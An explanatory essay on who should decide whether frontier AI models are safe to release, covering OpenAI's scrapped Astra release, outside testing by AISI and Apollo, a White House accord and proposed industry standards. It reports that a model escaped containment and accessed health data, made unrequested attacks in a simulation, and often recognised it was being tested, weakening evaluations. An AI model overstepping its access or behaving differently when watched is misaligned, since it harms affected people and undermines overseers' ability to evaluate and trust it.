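The news site Transformer published *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* the day after OpenAI confirmed its decision. Jackson (2026) credits the company but says it is negligent to rely on any private company to decide whether a new model is safe enough. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials about the access to health data. Companies also earn more if they have the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even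 if OpenAI keeps making good decisions, a competitor may not. Jackson wants regulation under which governments assess models before release.

Jackson's objection concerns the power to approve a release, rather than the power to refuse one. A reader replied under the article that only a model's creator can decide not to release it, which is true, since nobody proposes to force a company to sell a model it considers unsafe.

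Developers have some advantages in deciding whether a model is ready to release. They can see all the test results and the training data, and they can act quickly, as OpenAI did within weeks of releasing the previous model. They also know better than a regulator how much persistence a coding agent needs to be useful. A fixed pass mark from a regulator could do harm if companies trained their models to score well on the official test, especially as models increasingly recognise tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said that safety starts with what companies do, but that governments have an important role in setting standards, which should apply to the whole industry.

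The strongest evidence against leaving everything to developers is that outsiders find problems developers miss. OpenAI's own scope test found no unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra, but AISI's simulation did. A company can also change its own thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed the definition of one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The old definition covered models that could significantly help people who want to make these weapons, and the new one covers models that could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in the system card but a revision in its policy document.

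The value of outside testing is limited by the access testers get. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had measured were not substantial evidence either way. In its guidelines for safety cases, OpenAI promises auditors enough access to check the claims in a case, which would let them examine the company's own evidence as well as run short tests.

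On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for some outside checks. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but can't say whether a model passed unless the company has set a pass mark.

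Some developers now want a common standard. The Stack reports that after GPT-6 Astra was announced, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's work on the risks of self-improving AI, argued that companies should agree on limits for how hard a model may be to monitor, so that competition doesn't lead them all to lower their standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

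Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more detailed proposal around the start of December 2026, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passes an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. They say shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

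OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower values are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published. Even a perfect measure of capability would only determine when a developer must present its evidence. For the first level, OpenAI wants that evidence to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, but it has not yet published its own limit for this.
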